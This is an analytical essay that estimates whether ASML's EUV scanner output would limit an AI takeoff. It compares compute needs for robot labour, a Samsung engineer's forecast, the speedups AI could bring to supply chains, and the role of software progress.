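Scanners make up only about 2.4% of a data centre's cost by Patel's figures, but they could still limit a takeoff because factories can't print the chips without them. The low share does let buyers pay much more for scanners, as *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues for gas turbines. If AI companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of generation, the extra money would cover about 20 years of the turbine makers' current investment. Similarly, an extra $300 million for each of 65 scanners would cover about 11 years of ASML's spending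 on plant and equipment at its 2025 rate.

Extra money has so far raised chip prices much more than chip output. *Semiconductor Growth Forecasts Are Fantasy … Correction Is Inevitable* (Nenni, 2026) reports that semiconductor sales in April 2026 were 106.3% higher than a year earlier. But TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts chip market growth at only 11% in constant dollars and describes growth in chip equipment as low. These figures are a harsh test of Binder's reply, since a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and much of the money has only just arrived.

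Over a longer period, builders can compensate for lead times, but only if they expand the early stages of manufacturing first. If scanner output doubled every year and each machine took 17 months from the first grinding of its mirrors to its first production wafer, Zeiss would always have to start about 2.7 sets of mirrors for each machine that began producing wafers. An established industry could work like that, but Zeiss would first need more instruments and trained people, and getting them causes the delay.

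### How much computing would the robots need?

Binder's conclusion holds up better than his reply, because the existing scanners can print a very large number of chips. He starts from an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second is enough to match a human brain. People work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one worker takes, on average, less than a quarter of that computing speed. On these assumptions, a server with eight chips can do the work of about 130 people, or 16 per chip.

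A gigawatt can power about 330,000 Rubin processors at 3 kilowatts each, which is what three and a half scanners print in a year. If a Rubin did only as much work as one of the older chips in Binder's server, each scanner could print enough chips in a year to replace about 1.5 million workers. The table multiplies this by the roughly 350 scanners in use at the end of 2026, assuming they all print AI chips.

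| Computing needed per worker | Workers' worth of chips printed each year |
|---|---|
| Binder's central estimate | 540 million |
| 10 times as much | 54 million |
| 1,000 times as much | 540,000 |

Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years. The chips would probably be enough for that even in the middle row, but clearly not in the bottom row. The bottom row isn't far-fetched, because estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of about 10,000. Binder accepts that a thousandfold cost would slow growth a lot, but he doesn't expect it to last.

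Scanner production may not be the slowest industry to grow at first, either. The stock of scanners doubles from 350 to 700 in two and a half to a little over three years in all three scenarios, while electricity output takes about four years to double by Binder's figures. Electricity then doubles again in two years, and the scanner stock would have to grow 41% a year to match that. If the whole economy later doubled every year and needed chips in proportion, scanners would fall behind. This fits the objection that chips would become the bottleneck only after several doublings.

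A takeoff in AI research would be limited by chip supply much earlier than a takeoff in manufacturing. A factory needs only so many robot workers, but an AI company can always use more AI researchers, and each one takes computing power. Factories could therefore grow quickly for a while even if chip production grows slowly.

### A Samsung engineer's estimate

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States is much more pessimistic than Binder. Industry forecasts put the growth of advanced chip capacity at 14% a year. The engineer guesses that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise this to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two or three years. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of more than five. Capable humanoid robots would add little, since machines already do nearly everything in an advanced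 factory except maintenance and repair.

The argument depends mostly on the need for physical tests. A chip goes through thousands of process steps, and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. No simulation predicts this reliably, so engineers have to run real wafers, which can take months to pass through the factory. If one run takes three months, a factory can complete only four rounds of trial and correction a year, however fast AI analyses the results. The factory can try many settings in each round, though, and AI should be good at choosing them.

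The figures for ASML are less reliable. The engineer says in some places that ASML makes about 65 EUV machines a quarter, and in another that it makes about 65 a year. The yearly figure is right for 2026. The quarterly figure would mean 260 a year, which is more than ASML plans to make in any year through 2028.

The baseline is also out of date. ASML's low-NA output grew by nearly half in 2026, and the stock of scanners is growing by about 24% a year, already faster than the engineer expected advanced chip capacity to grow with AGI. Scanner stock and chip capacity are different measures, because newer chips need more EUV passes and factories also need other equipment. Still, ordinary demand for AI chips seems to have produced faster growth than the engineer thought superhuman office workers could.

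Applying the same proportional gain of 20–30% to growth of 24% would give 29–31% a year. But the engineer calls the gain a guess, so using a better baseline doesn't make the result much more reliable. The engineer also names evidence that would change the conclusion, including AI helping ASML go from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Output would have to grow 1.75x a year, slightly above the best average that looks plausible under full mobilization with human engineers.

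### What could AI labour speed up?

AI could remove much of the delay caused by planning and communication. It could forecast orders for thousands of suppliers, find the machine shop whose late castings will delay a frame, and prepare every supplier's expansion plan at once. In the earlier three-tier example, coordination alone cut the time to expand from 36 months to 18. A patient planner of ordinary intelligence could achieve much of that gain with data from all the suppliers, if they agreed to share it.

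AI could also speed up fault-finding. When a scanner fails a test after all its parts have passed theirs, AI could compare the scanner's sensor readings with those of every earlier machine. At Zeiss, AI could plan each correction to a mirror more accurately, so that the mirror needed fewer rounds of polishing and measurement. AI would not shorten steps that take a fixed time, such as endurance tests.

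AI could also coach new workers, but it would first have to acquire the experts' tacit knowledge. Forethought expects AI to take over chip research later than software research, partly because chip specialists pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship and don't work at AI companies. To have AI instructors in 2029, a programme would need to start recording the experts now.

Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain looks too high for this supply chain. Their threefold gain from better-run firms comes from bringing the average firm closer to the best, but Zeiss has no better competitor to imitate. Former office workers could double the workforce, but only after training. Binder argues that people freed from other jobs could do whatever AI can't, so output could still grow 20-fold if humans had to keep one task in 20. An accountant could soon learn to help install cleanroom pipes, but learning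 to correct a mirror takes much longer.

The next table gives estimates of how much time AI labour might save between the decision to expand and the first wafer from an extra scanner. The times without AI come from earlier examples, and the times with AI are guesses.

| Step | Months without AI | Months with AI | Where AI saves time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding all supplier tiers | 18 | 12 | Design, purchasing, calibration |
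| Making the mirrors | 6 | 5 | Fewer rounds of correction |
| Building the optics | 2 | 2 | – |
| Assembling and testing the scanner | 4 | 3 | Fault-finding |
| Shipping and rebuilding it | 5 | 3 | Guidance for less experienced engineers |
| Total | 35 | 25 | |

If each round of expansion doubled output and began only when the last had finished, growth would rise from 1.27x a year to 1.39x. That increases the annual growth rate by nearly half, which is more than the Samsung engineer's 20–30% but far from an explosion. Suppliers can overlap the rounds, so actual growth could be faster in both cases.

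Experience at AI companies is also a reason for caution about how much AI could speed up ASML's work. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI tools made engineering work about 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Engineering was just part of the research, and experiments needed computing power as well as labour. A larger part of ASML's work is physical, so the overall speedup there may be smaller.

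The quickest gain may come from fitting ASML's stronger light source to existing scanners. Heat problems might rule this out. AI researchers could help solve them but would still have to test their solutions on real machines.

### Software as a way round

AI companies can also get more capability from the chips they already have. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates had usually been too high. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

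A training run of that size requires few scanners. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's older Hopper chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 chips for three months. At the rate for Rubin, one scanner could print that many in about four months. Even a run ten times larger would require the yearly output of three or four scanners. A shortage of scanners therefore limits the total computing available for experiments and serving customers much more than it limits any one training run.

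Estimates of how fast software improves vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, the thousandfold shortage in the table of robot workers would disappear in about four years.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured much slower progress in a small experiment. (Patel here is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not the chip analyst.) They trained models with combinations of publicly available methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, that is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9x a year. But they used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and left out the training that comes after a model has learned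 to predict text. They also had no access to the companies' secret methods.

The small scale may matter because some methods help only large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If hardware stopped growing, AI companies would lose some of the gains that had come from bigger runs. Davidson thinks the loss would be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and scale doesn't grow enough in that time to inflate the result much.

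Software progress may even be speeding up. OpenAI has published data on how well its models predict unseen text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from these data that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The world's stock of scanners grew by only about a quarter in 2026, so more scanners can't explain the change, although OpenAI may have increased its share of the chips. Prediction error is only a rough guide to what a finished model can do.

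Wafer capacity grows by about 25% a year in the commercial boom and 43% in the war economy. Davidson and Hadshar say that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, or 1.41x a year, and the table treats this as the gain per wafer. Multiplying wafer growth, the gain per wafer and software progress gives the growth of "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for how well software uses it.

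| Software gain each year | Doubling time, commercial boom | Doubling time, war economy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 months | 11.8 months |
| 2x | 6.6 months | 6.0 months |
| 6x | 3.5 months | 3.3 months |

The war economy shortens each doubling by almost three months with no software progress, but by less than a week with 6x software progress. In the 6x row, software accounts for about three quarters of the doublings in the commercial boom, in line with the 60–80% of AI progress that *My picture of the present in AI* attributes to algorithms.

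Software progress depends on hardware, but the table treats the two as independent. Researchers need chips to test new methods, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If fewer new chips meant fewer experiments, a shortage of scanners would slow software too, and mobilization would save more time than the lower rows show. It is hard to say how much more, because better software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

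Chips could become more of a constraint once AI does all the research. AI companies can now run short of good researchers as well as computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* reports that Anthropic expects the available compute to set the pace almost entirely if AI could fully improve itself. AI companies could then turn every extra chip into more research labour. But each software generation takes about three months and new scanner capacity takes two or three years, so AI could go through about ten generations before the first extra scanner printed a wafer. If those generations brought large gains, most of the takeoff would happen on chips from scanners that ASML had already built or planned.
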